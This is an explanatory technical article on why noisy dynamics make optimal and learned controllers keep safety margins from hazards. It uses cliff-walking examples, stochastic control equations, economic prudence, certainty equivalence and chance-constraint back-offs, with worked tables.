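# Safety Margins in Optimal and Learned Control under Random Dynamics

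## What hazards, noise and safety margins are

In control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, a safety margin is the extra distance that a walker, vehicle or robot keeps from something harmful because its movements are partly random. For example, a walker on a clifftop wants to reach the next village quickly without falling, and the shortest path runs beside the edge. In still air, a sure-footed walker's steps all land where intended, so a path half a metre from the drop is as safe as one fifty metres inland, and the shortest path is best. If gusts of wind occasionally push the walker a step sideways, sometimes towards the sea, the best path is further inland, even though the walker wants to arrive soon and avoid a fall just as much as before.

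Engineers call this kind of randomness noise. When a system's movements are noisy, the behavior with the lowest average cost usually stays further from danger than the best behavior in the same system without noise, and it is often slower. This happens even when the goals include no special aversion to danger. But some problems have a property called certainty equivalence, which means that the optimal feedback rule is the same with and without noise, and in others it is better to respond to uncertainty by moving faster.

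Researchers often study the cliff path as a grid of squares. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) contains a version with weather. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the lower left corner to the lower right, and the cliff lies along the direct route. Each step carries a penalty of 1, while falling off the cliff carries a penalty of 50 and sends the agent back to the start. There are four kinds of weather, one clear and three icy, which differ only in the odds of slipping. Ice makes a slip more likely at six squares near the cliff. The short path along the bottom is comparatively safe in clear weather, but a detour through the upper rows is often better in ice.

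### States, costs and policies

The *state* of a system is what one must know about the present to predict what comes next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines the system's future regardless of how it reached that state. Position may be enough for the walker, but the state of a cyclist on the same path must also include speed, because a fast cyclist half a metre from the edge is in a different situation from a slow one.

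An *action* is what the decision-maker chooses in a state, such as a step north or a turn of the handlebars. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. If a gust blows a walker off course, a policy still gives an action for the new position, whereas a route, which is a fixed list of moves, may no longer lead anywhere sensible.

A *cost* is a number that measures what a step uses up or damages, such as the time or fuel it takes or the injury it causes. Much of the literature on learning uses rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. A *hazard* is a set of states, such as a cliff, wall or obstacle, that is costly or forbidden to enter. The cliff in the icy grid has a cost equal to fifty ordinary steps plus the walk back from the start, so an agent could in principle find the risk of falling worthwhile. If the designer forbids the cliff outright, the agent does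 not have that option.

*Clearance* is the distance between a path and a hazard. The *safety margin* is the part of that distance beyond what the noise-free optimal path would keep. If the best path runs half a metre from the edge in still air and two metres from it in gusts, the clearance in gusts is two metres and the margin is one and a half. A single path is therefore not enough to determine the margin. A walker may keep two metres from the edge even in still air because the ground nearer to it is boggy, so the same two metres of clearance in gusts would include no margin.

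A noisy place is also not the same as a hazard. In one of Gammelli and colleagues' exercises, a drone must cross a 20-by-20 grid with a storm in it. At the centre of the storm, every attempted move goes in a random direction; ten squares away, the chance of this is still about 60%. Yet entering the storm carries no penalty in itself. The drone incurs a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches its goal, and 100 if it has not arrived after a hundred steps. If the best policy avoids the centre, that is because random moves waste time and fuel.

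The standard mathematical model for all these cases is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which time runs in steps. At step $t$ the system is in state $x_t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action, and a random disturbance $w_t$ (the gust) occurs. The state, action and disturbance together determine the next state. The probability of each disturbance may depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. The state can include the relevant part of the past, so the model also covers disturbances that depend on history. For example, if gusts come in spells, the state can include whether the last minute was windy.

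For a policy that starts in state $x_0$ and runs for $T$ steps, the expected total cost is

$$J_\pi(x_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,g_T(x_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t\big(x_t,\pi_t(x_t),w_t\big)\right].$$

Here $g_t$ is the cost of step $t$, $g_T$ is a final cost that depends on where the system ends up, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over all possible sequences of gusts. Gammelli and colleagues call this objective *risk-neutral* because it compares policies only by their average performance. A risk-neutral policy can still be cautious. If one walk in a thousand ends in a fall, and a fall has the same cost as 5,000 steps, then falls add the equivalent of five steps to the expected cost of the walk, so a risk-neutral walker will take up to five extra steps to eliminate them.

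The *cost-to-go* of a state is the expected future cost from that state under the best policy. It is like a map of the headland that marks each spot with the average cost of the rest of the journey. Its negative is the *value function* of reinforcement learning.

One of the two main ways to find a good policy is planning, which starts from a model of the probabilities and costs. The classic planning method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end. The cost-to-go at the last moment is the final cost. One step earlier, for each state, the method adds the immediate cost of each action to the average cost-to-go of the states that may follow, and keeps the action with the lowest total. Repeating this back to the start gives an action for every state. Gammelli and colleagues point to two weaknesses: the method needs an accurate model, and the work grows exponentially with the number of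 state variables. Six variables with a hundred possible values each make a trillion states.

Reinforcement learning can work without a model. An agent tries actions, observes the states and rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards the actions that have led to more reward in the long run. On the cliff path, a planner that knows the gust probabilities can calculate how far inland to walk before setting out, but an agent that learns by trial with no prior knowledge has to experience some gusts first, and probably some falls.

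### Three sources of randomness

*Transition noise* is randomness in the next state that remains even when the dynamics are fully known. *Model uncertainty* is ignorance of the true dynamics, which more data could reduce. Both appear in another cliff-walking grid, from *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), where three obstacle squares stand between the start and the goal. The air may be calm, or there may be a wind towards the north, east, south or west, and the agent does not know which of these five cases holds. If there is a wind, each move has a one-in-four chance of being followed by a push of one extra square in the wind's direction. That chance is transition noise, because it remains even if the agent knows the wind's direction. Not knowing which case holds is model uncertainty, which the agent can resolve by observing the wind's effect.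 For example, if it drifts north once, it can rule out the other four cases.

*Exploration noise*, unlike the other kinds, comes from the agent itself. A learner that always took the action it currently rated highest might never discover a better one, so many learning methods pick an action at random some fraction of the time. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) warn that such a learner might crash a helicopter repeatedly. Without outside knowledge, it has to enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

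Exploration noise can itself produce a safety margin. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section, gives the example of a robot whose best route passes the top of a flight of stairs. A learning method called SARSA estimates the value of the policy the robot is actually carrying out, including its random steps, so it learns a policy that keeps the robot away from the stairs. Another method, Q-learning, estimates the value of the best policy without exploration, so its estimates don't account for the danger of the robot's random steps. In a small worked example from the same section, the best first move under SARSA is to go right when the agent explores 20% of the time. When the agent explores 10% of the time in the same environment, the best first move is to go up, as it is under the best policy without exploration.

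Many authors divide uncertainty into two kinds instead of three. They call uncertainty that more data would reduce *epistemic* and uncertainty inherent in the data *aleatoric*. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts the policy's randomness as aleatoric, along with random rewards and transitions. This makes sense for estimating values, because all three add scatter to the learner's targets. It is too coarse for safety margins, because a designer can eliminate exploration noise after training but not disturbances such as wind.

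The three sources can lead to similar caution because each widens the range of places where the agent may end up after its next move, and near a cliff some of those places are over the edge. But the reasons for the caution differ, and so does how long it should last. A margin against gusts should remain as long as the gusts do, one against ignorance should shrink as data come in, and one against exploration should go when exploration stops. Errors also build up differently, since independent gusts from both sides partly cancel over a long walk, while a walker who is wrong about the prevailing wind makes the same error at every step.

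A planner computes its margin from the noise in its model, regardless of the actual wind. If the model assumes still air, the planner will send the walker along the edge even in a gale.

### Three causes of a margin

If the claim about the cliff path is right, noise alone can produce a margin under a risk-neutral objective, which counts each possible fall as its penalty times its probability. A second possible cause is a *risk-averse* objective, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability does. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which the two objectives favor different policies in the same environment, with the same noise. One policy has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and the other $310+2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. A risk-neutral agent chooses the first. But that policy sometimes returns only $44+2\gamma$,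 while the second never returns less than its average. An agent that judges policies by their worst outcome, the most extreme form of risk aversion, therefore chooses the second.

Most risk-averse objectives lie between the average and the worst case, and a parameter sets how much extra weight bad outcomes get. García and Fernández note that the pure worst-case criterion is generally too restrictive, because it lets severe but extremely rare events determine the policy. In one cliff world, an algorithm based on this criterion was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

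The remaining cause is a constraint that someone imposes. A landowner puts up a fence two metres from the drop, or a regulator sets a chance constraint, which requires the probability of entering a hazard to stay below a set level. García and Fernández describe constraints as restrictions on the space of allowable policies. The agent takes the allowed policy with the highest expected return. In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cumulative safety cost within a budget. Some constraints don't depend on noise. The fence keeps the walker back even on a still day, but a limit on the probability of falling has no effect unless there is some chance of a fall.

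Suppose someone at a distance sees a walker keep two metres from the edge. The walker may be risk-neutral in strong gusts, or terrified of heights in mild ones, or there may be a sign. The walker keeps the same distance in each case, so the observer cannot tell the cause from it.

Closer observation would not always show which explanation is right, because in some cases the explanations are mathematically interchangeable. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique, replaces a constraint with a penalty on whatever the constraint limits. A walker who obeys a limit on the probability of falling may therefore behave exactly like a risk-neutral walker who has no limit but faces a larger penalty for a fall. Risk aversion can be just as hard to distinguish from model uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) studies an objective based on conditional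 value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst given fraction of outcomes. It shows that this objective equals the expected loss under the worst modelling errors within a given limit. A risk-averse agent that treats its model as accurate can therefore choose the same actions as a risk-neutral agent that allows for errors in its model. García and Fernández report a similar equivalence for objectives based on exponential utility. *RAP* (2022), a paper on planning for robots, treats the equivalence as an advantage, because a robot that optimises CVaR gains some protection against errors in its own predictions.

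To find the cause, one has to change something or know something beyond the path itself. Changing only the noise can reveal a fence, since a walker behind one may keep the same distance in any wind. It will not distinguish a risk-neutral walker from a risk-averse one, because both have reason to move when the wind rises. To tell them apart, one needs numerical values for the costs and the noise to compute where a risk-neutral walker would go. Any distance beyond that needs another explanation, which may be risk aversion, a constraint, or a misjudgment of the wind.

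The kinds of evidence differ in how well they isolate the cause of a safety margin. A mathematical derivation can prove that the best path must shift under stated assumptions and identify which assumptions the result needs, but it cannot establish that real systems meet them. Computed examples allow a clean comparison because researchers specify the objective and can change only the noise, though most of these examples are small. In experiments on people, the experimenter can set the penalties, measure how much each person's movements scatter, and compare the distance each person keeps from the hazard with the risk-neutral optimum for that scatter. The experimenter can only partly observe what people want, however. Trained robots show whether a learning process finds the margin that theory predicts, though exploration noise and deliberate variation in the training simulations may add to the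 effect of transition noise. Aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars show margins at full scale and with real consequences, but their causes are the hardest to isolate because engineers can combine noise models, heavy penalties and fixed limits in one system.

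## Why minimising expected cost moves the path away from a hazard

In still air, the cost of aiming a step at a spot is the cost of standing there. Gusts can carry the step elsewhere, so its cost becomes the average over all the places it may end, weighted by their probabilities. A risk-neutral walker compares these averages. Near a drop, the average is far higher than the cost of the spot itself, and this alone moves the best path away from the edge.

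Suppose that a fall costs $K$ and that standing anywhere on the clifftop costs nothing, so the cost drops from $K$ to zero in a single step at the edge. Gusts displace the walker by a Gaussian (bell-curve) amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A walker who aims at a distance $d$ inland falls with probability $\Phi(-d/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below $z$. The expected cost is therefore 16% of $K$ at one standard deviation from the edge, 2.3% at two and 0.13% at three. Averaging over the gusts turns the step into a slope, half of which lies on the clifftop, where the cost would be zero in still air.

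The gusts blow inland as often as out to sea, so on average they don't move the walker. But a push inland makes the walk slightly longer at most, while an equal push towards the sea may add $K$ to the cost.

### The best clearance for a single step

If distance from the edge were free, the walker would want as much of it as possible. Let each metre of clearance add $c$ to the cost of the walk. For a single step, the walker then chooses $d$ to minimise

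$$c\,d+K\,\Phi(-d/s).$$

An extra centimetre inland always costs the same. What it buys is protection from the gusts that would have carried the walker over the edge by less than a centimetre, and these become rarer as $d$ grows. At the best clearance the price equals the benefit:

$$c=\frac{K}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2s^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=s\sqrt{2\ln\frac{K}{c\,s\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

The table gives the result for $K=1000$ and $c=1$, which makes a fall as bad as a thousand metres of clearance.

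| Standard deviation of the gusts (m) | Best clearance (m) | Best clearance in standard deviations | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 3.7 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 | 27 | 2.7 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 166 | 1.7 | 1 in 21 |
| 242 | 242 | 1.0 | 1 in 6 |
| 300 | 227 | 0.8 | 1 in 4 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 |

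Without noise the best clearance is zero, so all the clearance in the table is safety margin. For gusts of ordinary size, the margin grows almost in proportion to $s$, but not quite fast enough to keep the chance of a fall constant. When $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the walker moves more than four times as far inland but is still more than five times as likely to fall. Stronger gusts mean that the same reduction in risk requires a larger move inland, so a risk-neutral walker accepts a higher risk.

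The clearance depends much less on the penalty than on the noise, because the penalty $K$ appears only inside a logarithm and a square root. With $s=0.5$, making the penalty for a fall ten times as large raises the clearance from 1.83 to 2.12 metres, and making it a thousand times as large raises the clearance to 2.61. Doubling the noise alone raises it to 3.46. A designer can therefore get the margin nearly right without knowing whether the penalty for a collision should be one million or ten million, but underestimating the noise by half makes the margin far too small.

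This insensitivity depends on the Gaussian's thin tails, which make large gusts extremely rare. If the gusts were uniform between $-b$ and $b$, the best clearance would be exactly $b$ when $K$ is above $2bc$, and zero when it is below. If the chance of a gust larger than $d$ fell only as $1/d^3$, multiplying the penalty by ten would raise the clearance by 78%. A designer can therefore safely guess the penalty only if they know that extreme gusts are rare.

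At the bottom of the table the margin shrinks again, because clearance does less to prevent a fall when the noise is very large. One more metre inland lowers the chance of a fall by at most about $0.4/s$. Once $K$ times that amount is less than $c$, any clearance raises the expected cost, so the walker does best to follow the edge. With $K=1000$ this happens only in unrealistically strong gusts: the margin peaks at $s=242$ metres and vanishes at $s=399$ metres. With $K=10$, it peaks at $s=2.4$ metres and vanishes at $s=4$ metres.

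### Many steps

A walk has many steps, and a walker whom one gust has pushed towards the edge can step back before the next. The cost of a push is then its effect on the rest of the walk, which the cost-to-go measures. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, uses the standard equation for this case, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Let $x$ be the distance from the hazard, $b$ the velocity that the system would have anyway, and $u$ the velocity that the controller adds. The noise adds variance $\nu$ per unit of time. Being at $x$ costs $V$ per unit of time and effort costs $\frac12Ru^2$. In one dimension, with primes for derivatives with respect to $x$, the cost-to-go $J(x,t)$ satisfies

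$$-\frac{\partial J}{\partial t}=\min_u\left[\tfrac12Ru^2+V+(b+u)J'+\tfrac12\nu J''\right].$$

According to the equation, the expected cost of the rest of the journey falls over a short interval by the cost the controller incurs in that interval plus the change in $J$ caused by the movement.

The last term comes from the same averaging argument. Over a short time $h$, the noise moves the system by about $\sqrt{\nu h}$ in one direction or the other. The average of $J$ over those two points exceeds $J$ at the midpoint by about $\frac12\nu h J''$, where $J''$ is the curvature of the cost-to-go. Noise therefore adds cost where the graph of $J$ bends upwards and adds none where it is straight.

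Minimising over $u$ gives $u=-J'/R$. The best action pushes the state in the direction that lowers the cost-to-go $J$. It pushes harder where $J$ is steeper and more gently where effort is penalised more heavily. Because the noise term does not contain $u$, noise can change the action only by changing the slope of $J$.

How much it does so, for small noise, follows from an expansion by Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*. They write the cost-to-go as $J=J_0+\nu J_1+\dots$, where $J_0$ is the cost-to-go without noise, and collect terms of equal order. The result for $J_1$ has a simple meaning: it is half the curvature of $J_0$, added up along the noise-free path $\bar x_\tau$ from the present state to the end,

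$$J_1(x,t)=\tfrac12\int_t^T J_0''(\bar x_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Because the action depends on the slope of $J$, one more derivative gives the change in the action:

$$u-u_0\approx-\frac{\nu}{2R}\int_t^T J_0'''(\bar x_\tau,\tau)\,\frac{\partial\bar x_\tau}{\partial x}\,d\tau .$$

The last factor is how far the later path moves when the present position shifts slightly. In one dimension it is positive, because noise-free optimal paths from neighbouring starting points do not cross. The third derivative of the noise-free cost-to-go, which is the rate at which its curvature changes with distance, therefore determines the sign of the change. Near most hazards the curvature decreases with distance, so the third derivative is negative and noise makes the controller push harder away from the hazard.

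A crumbling cliff shows the size of the effect. Suppose the danger rises gradually, so that walking at distance $y$ costs $y$ for the detour and $1/y$ for the state of the ground. In still air the best distance is one metre. For any smooth penalty $g(y)$, small noise moves the best distance by about

$$-\frac{\nu}{2}\,\frac{g'''(y)}{g''(y)},$$

which at one metre comes to $1.5\,\nu$. Gusts of 10 centimetres either way produce a margin of 1.5 centimetres, and gusts of 20 centimetres produce nearly 6. At the sharp cliff, gusts with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres called for 41 centimetres. The scaling differs too: a soft hazard gives a margin proportional to the variance of the noise, and a sharp one gives a margin roughly proportional to the standard deviation.

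The same formula explains why the margin in the table peaks where it does. If the noise is added a little at a time, each addition acts on a penalty that the earlier noise has smoothed into $K\,\Phi(-d/s)$. The third derivative of this smoothed penalty is negative when $d > s$ and positive when $d < s$. More noise therefore moves the walker inland as long as the best clearance exceeds one standard deviation, and back towards the edge after that.

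### Prudence

Economists encountered the third derivative when they studied whether a household that is unsure of next year's income saves more than it would if it were sure of receiving the average. The household saves until a little more spending today is worth as much as the same amount is expected to be worth next year. Uncertainty therefore increases saving only if it raises next year's expected *marginal* utility, which is the benefit of one more unit of spending. Leland and Sandmo showed around 1970 that this requires a positive third derivative of the utility function. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, worked out how large the response is.

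Kimball calls the ratio $-v'''/v''$ the *prudence* of a utility function $v$. For a small risk, the extra wealth needed to offset the effect of the uncertainty on today's spending is prudence times half the variance. Setting $v=-g$ gives the formula for the margin at the crumbling cliff, so the margin is a precautionary saving of distance rather than money.

Prudence differs from the economist's measure of risk aversion, $-v''/v'$. In Kimball's terms, risk aversion is how much one dislikes uncertainty and would avoid it if possible, whereas prudence is the tendency to prepare for it. A consumer with a quadratic utility function has the dislike without the preparation: such a consumer would pay to be rid of the risk but saves nothing extra because of it. (Economists call any consumer with a concave utility function risk-averse. In control terms a consumer who maximises expected utility is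 risk-neutral, because the curvature is in the costs.)

Similarly, the fact that gusts make a walk worse is not evidence that they change the best way to walk.

### Certainty equivalence

The cleanest case in which noise makes everything worse and changes nothing is the linear–quadratic problem. Suppose a walker should keep to a line, is now a distance $x$ from it, and pays the square of the correction $u$ plus the square of the distance that remains after a gust $w$. The expected cost is

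$$u^2+\mathbb{E}\,(x+u+w)^2=u^2+(x+u)^2+s^2 .$$

The best correction is $u=-x/2$. It doesn't depend on $s$, because the gusts add the same amount, $s^2$, to the expected cost of every correction.

The same happens over many steps if the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is additive and independent from step to step. The noise-free cost-to-go is then a quadratic function of the state, so its curvature is the same everywhere and noise raises the cost-to-go by the same amount at every state. The optimal policy is therefore the same as it would be without noise, a property called certainty equivalence, but the path still changes. The walker in gusts wanders about the line and corrects constantly, but at each position makes the correction that would be best in still air.

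A quadratic cost describes a cliff poorly because it penalises being five metres too far inland as much as being five metres too far out to sea, and it does not jump at the cliff edge. If an engineer asks a controller to track a line beside a drop and penalises only the squared distance from the line, noise will not produce a safety margin, however strong it is. Noise produces a margin only when the cost is asymmetric, for example when it rises more sharply on one side of the line.

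Noise shifts the path only if this asymmetry exists at the system's current position. On a ridge with equal cliffs on both sides, the curvature of the cost-to-go is symmetric about the centre line, so the third derivative is zero there and noise gives a walker on the line no reason to move. A walker to the left of the line is closer to the left-hand cliff, where the cost-to-go curves more strongly, and should correct towards the middle more firmly than it would without noise.

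Certainty equivalence also fails if the noise varies from place to place. If the gusts are stronger near the edge, the noise term is $\frac12\nu(x)J''$, which varies with $x$ even when $J''$ is constant, so a walker with purely quadratic costs will move to calmer ground. Certainty equivalence also fails under nonlinear dynamics and some risk-averse objectives, such as those that average an exponential of the total cost.

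### The case for ignoring the noise

Few real problems have exactly linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but a controller that ignores noise still does remarkably well when the problem is smooth.

*Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) analyses nominal model predictive control, a method that many engineers use. At each step, the controller plans the rest of the path as if there were no noise, carries out the first action, observes where the system has ended up, and plans again. It therefore responds to disturbances only after they occur. For noise of amplitude $\sigma$, the paper proves that the controller's actions differ from the best ones by an amount of order $\sigma^2$ and that its expected cost exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $\sigma^4$. When the noise is small, halving it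 divides the excess cost by about sixteen.

The fourth power arises because the expected cost is nearly flat around a smooth minimum. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ shifts the best action by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$, as the third-derivative formula shows. An action that differs from the best one by $\delta$ raises the expected cost by an amount of order $\delta^2$, so ignoring the noise raises it by an amount of order $\sigma^4$. At the crumbling cliff, a walker who ignores gusts of 10 centimetres stays 1.5 centimetres too close to the edge, which adds about 0.0002 to a total cost of 2.

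Mohamed and colleagues credit the original version of this result to a 1971 paper by Wendell Fleming. In their tests on two one-dimensional systems, the noise-free rule did as well as or better than a numerical solution of the full noisy problem. No policy can have a lower expected cost than an exact solution of that problem, so the numerical solution's worse results must come from its approximations, which were a grid of 200 states and averages estimated from random samples. This is a practical reason to use the noise-free rule, because a controller that accounts for noise inaccurately may do worse than one that leaves it out. However, neither system contained a hazard.

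The proof by Messerer and colleagues has four main assumptions:

- The dynamics and costs are smooth, with derivatives of every order.
- No constraint limits the states or the actions.
- Each state has a single best action, and the cost curves upwards around it.
- The noise is independent from step to step, has mean zero and stays within fixed bounds.

The noise is assumed to be bounded largely for convenience; Messerer and colleagues note that Gaussian noise would also work if the costs did not grow too fast. Requiring a single best action excludes an obstacle that the system can pass equally well on either side, and Kappen shows that strong noise can change the best policy entirely in such a case. For most hazards, though, the first two assumptions are the problem.

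At the sharp cliff, the optimal path without noise is exactly on the edge. In gusts of any strength, a walker on that path falls half the time, at an expected cost of 500. The best policy has an expected cost of 0.43 when $s=0.1$, and this falls to zero as the noise does. The loss from using the noise-free policy therefore approaches 500 as the noise vanishes, so it is not of fourth order in the noise, or of any positive order.

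This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody would program a robot to walk exactly on an edge. If the walker instead keeps a fixed five centimetres from the edge, the expected cost is 0.05 with $s=0.01$, which is almost exactly the optimum, but 309 with $s=0.1$. The noise-free rule with a small fixed allowance works well until the noise is comparable with the allowance, and then it fails abruptly.

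Smoothing the edge into a steep penalty satisfies the theorem but does not remove the problem, because the theorem covers only sufficiently small noise and gives no threshold. A numerical example by Messerer and colleagues shows where the limit can lie. A controller tries to hold an unstable one-dimensional system near zero over ten steps, and a smoothed penalty discourages it from letting the system go below $-0.1$. At each step the noise pushes the system up or down by $\sigma$ with equal probability, which leaves few enough possible histories to compute the true optimum. For small $\sigma$, the loss grows as $\sigma^4$ and the difference in actions as $\sigma^2$, as the theorem predicts. For the higher of the starting positions they tried, this pattern breaks down at about $\sigma=0.1$, which is also the value at which a single push can carry the system from its target to the bound.

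The fourth-order result is therefore consistent with the margin at the cliff edge. In open country, ignoring the wind barely raises the expected cost. A planner has to take the wind into account once a plausible gust or run of gusts could push the path to a place where the cost changes sharply. Messerer and colleagues similarly expect controllers that account for uncertainty to do significantly better only when disturbances are large or constraints matter.

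### Hazards that the system may never enter

Some designers forbid a hazard instead of penalising it, requiring the system to stay inside a region with probability one. If the noise never stops, the noise-free solution is then useless near the boundary. That solution can let the system rest against the boundary at no extra cost, but constant noise makes this impossible even for an instant.

Han and Tu (2021), in *Remarks on the vanishing viscosity process of state-constraint Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, studied how the noisy solution approaches the noise-free one as the noise fades. When the penalty on effort is proportional to the square of the push, the noisy cost-to-go grows without limit near the wall, in proportion to $-\nu \log d$, where $\nu$ is the noise variance and $d$ is the distance to the wall. The noise-free cost-to-go stays finite up to the wall. Differentiating the logarithm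 shows that, close to the wall, the best action is to push inwards with speed $\nu/d$. With a variance of 0.01 square metres per second, that speed is 10 centimetres per second at a distance of 10 centimetres, and a metre per second at one centimetre. It does not depend on the weight given to effort, although a larger weight raises the cost-to-go near the wall.

The smooth expansion is also no longer guaranteed to hold here. In a smooth problem, the noisy and noise-free costs-to-go differ by an amount proportional to the noise variance. With a wall, Han and Tu proved only that the difference away from the wall is at most proportional to the standard deviation, which is much larger than the variance when the noise is small. Their general result assumes that the running cost is lowest at the wall, as in the cliff example. The true difference may be smaller than this bound. For instance, if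 the running cost is zero throughout a strip along the wall and suitably regular elsewhere, the noisy cost-to-go exceeds the noise-free one by an amount at most proportional to the variance.

The best push also grows as $1/d$ for some effort costs that are not quadratic. Nikitin (2026), in *Boundary gradient asymptotics for superquadratic viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equations via optimal control*, considers an effort cost that grows as the $q$-th power of the push, with $q$ between 1 and 2, so strong pushes are penalised less than in the quadratic case. The cost-to-go then stays finite at the wall, but its slope becomes infinite. For noise with a variance of 2 per unit of time, the best inward push approaches $q/d$ near the wall. Because $q$ exceeds 1, this push is strong enough to keep the system from ever reaching the wall. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions had proved the formula for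 regions of certain shapes, such as balls, and conjectured that it holds much more widely. Nikitin proved it for every bounded region with a sufficiently smooth boundary.

Nikitin also treats running costs that rise steeply near the wall. If they rise faster than $1/d^q$, the best push grows faster than $1/d$, and the noise no longer affects its leading term. The system then avoids the wall mainly because the running cost is high there, as it would be without noise. Most of its clearance is therefore not a safety margin in the sense used here.

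With feedback, noise matters mainly in a strip near the hazard. In a time $\tau$, noise spreads the system over a distance of about $\sqrt{\nu\tau}$, while a controller that moves at speed $v$ covers $v\tau$. These distances are equal at $\nu/v$, which sets the approximate width of the strip. Farther out, the controller can move away faster than the noise spreads. With the same variance of 0.01 and a speed of one metre per second, the strip is about a centimetre wide. A walker who moves only once a second, in the same wind, faces a standard deviation of 10 centimetres per step and, with the earlier penalty, needs a margin of 41 centimetres. Much of the margin in the single-step example exists because the walker cannot correct in time.

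These results assume that the controller can apply unlimited force, which real motors and legs cannot do. With limited force and Gaussian gusts, no policy is certain to keep the system out of a hazard, because a long enough run of bad gusts will push it in. A designer then has to assign a finite penalty to entering the hazard or accept some small probability of entering it.

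## How much distance a safety requirement demands

If a designer accepts a small probability of entering a hazard, the noise and the quality of the steering determine the minimum clearance. The penalties for a fall and a detour don't affect that minimum, though either may be a reason to keep more clearance.

### A limit at one moment

Suppose that the chance of a fall on the walker's next step must not exceed $\varepsilon$. In Gaussian gusts with standard deviation $s$, a walker who aims $d$ metres inland falls with probability $\Phi(-d/s)$, so the requirement is

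$$d\ge z\,s,\qquad\text{where}\quad\Phi(-z)=\varepsilon .$$

Engineers call the distance $zs$ the *back-off*. They move the limit back by that amount and then plan as if the tightened limit were the real one and there were no noise.

| Allowed chance of a fall | Back-off in standard deviations, Gaussian noise | Back-off in standard deviations, if only the standard deviation is known |
|---|---|---|
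| 5% | 1.64 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1,000 |

The back-off is exactly proportional to the standard deviation, unlike the margin that a penalty produces. In gusts of 10 centimetres, limiting the risk to 0.1% requires a back-off of 31 centimetres. This limit changes nothing for the risk-neutral walker with the thousand-metre penalty, who would keep 41 centimetres away without it. In gusts of 100 metres, the limit requires 309 metres, but the same walker would otherwise keep only 166. A chance constraint rules out the higher risk that a risk-neutral walker accepts in stronger noise.

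The back-offs in the second column of the table depend on the Gaussian's thin tails. Those in the third column come from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with the given standard deviation, and they are too large for most purposes. A designer who has recordings of the noise can do better than either column by using them to set the back-off. In *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026) do this with conformal prediction, which ranks the deviations in a sample and takes one near the top as the bound. In its basic form, the method needs at least 99 samples for a 1% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. They tested their version on a simulated car and a small real drone, both under non-Gaussian noise, and the systems met their limits at the intended rate.

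Over several steps, the back-off depends on whether the errors are independent. If each step adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$ and the walker never corrects, the total error after a hundred steps has standard deviation $10s$, compared with $100s$ if the same error repeats at every step. A planner that treats a persistent error as independent noise therefore keeps only a tenth of the back-off it needs over those hundred steps. *Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a rocket that has lost part of its thrust, where the flight computer's estimate of the remaining thrust may be slightly wrong for the rest of the ascent. The paper applies the back-off formula to limits such as heating and air pressure, with a standard deviation that accounts for the error's persistence.

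Steering reduces the back-off. If the walker removes half of the current deviation at each step, the standard deviation settles at $1.15s$, however long the walk is.

### A limit on the whole journey

Limiting the chance of a fall to 1% at each of a hundred steps is a weak guarantee for the whole walk. If the steps are independent and each carries the full 1% risk, 63% of walks include a fall. A *joint* chance constraint instead limits the probability of any fall during the walk.

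Computing that probability exactly means integrating over a hundred positions at once, so planners usually use Boole's inequality, or the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) uses it to turn one limit on several simultaneous constraints into a separate limit on each. For a hundred-step walk with an overall limit of 1%, each step may then have a 0.01% chance of a fall, and the back-off rises from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations.

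For independent steps the bound is almost exact, since the true requirement is 3.718. It becomes conservative when one run of gusts can cause violations at many steps. Suppose the walker follows a compass course parallel to the edge and never corrects for drift. The standard deviation at the last step is $10s$, so the union bound with equal shares requires a course $37s$ inland. The bound counts a walk ten times if it is beyond the edge at ten steps, although the walk is only one failure. By symmetry, a walk that has reached the edge is at least as likely to end beyond it as on the safe side. The chance of ever crossing is therefore at most twice the chance of being beyond the edge at the end, so a course $26s$ inland is enough.

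### Spending a risk budget

Part of this waste comes from giving every step an equal share of the allowed risk. The drifting walker is in almost no danger during the first fifty steps, so their shares go mostly unused. With shares that follow the actual danger, the union bound requires $32s$ instead of $37s$. The remaining excess comes from the bound itself.

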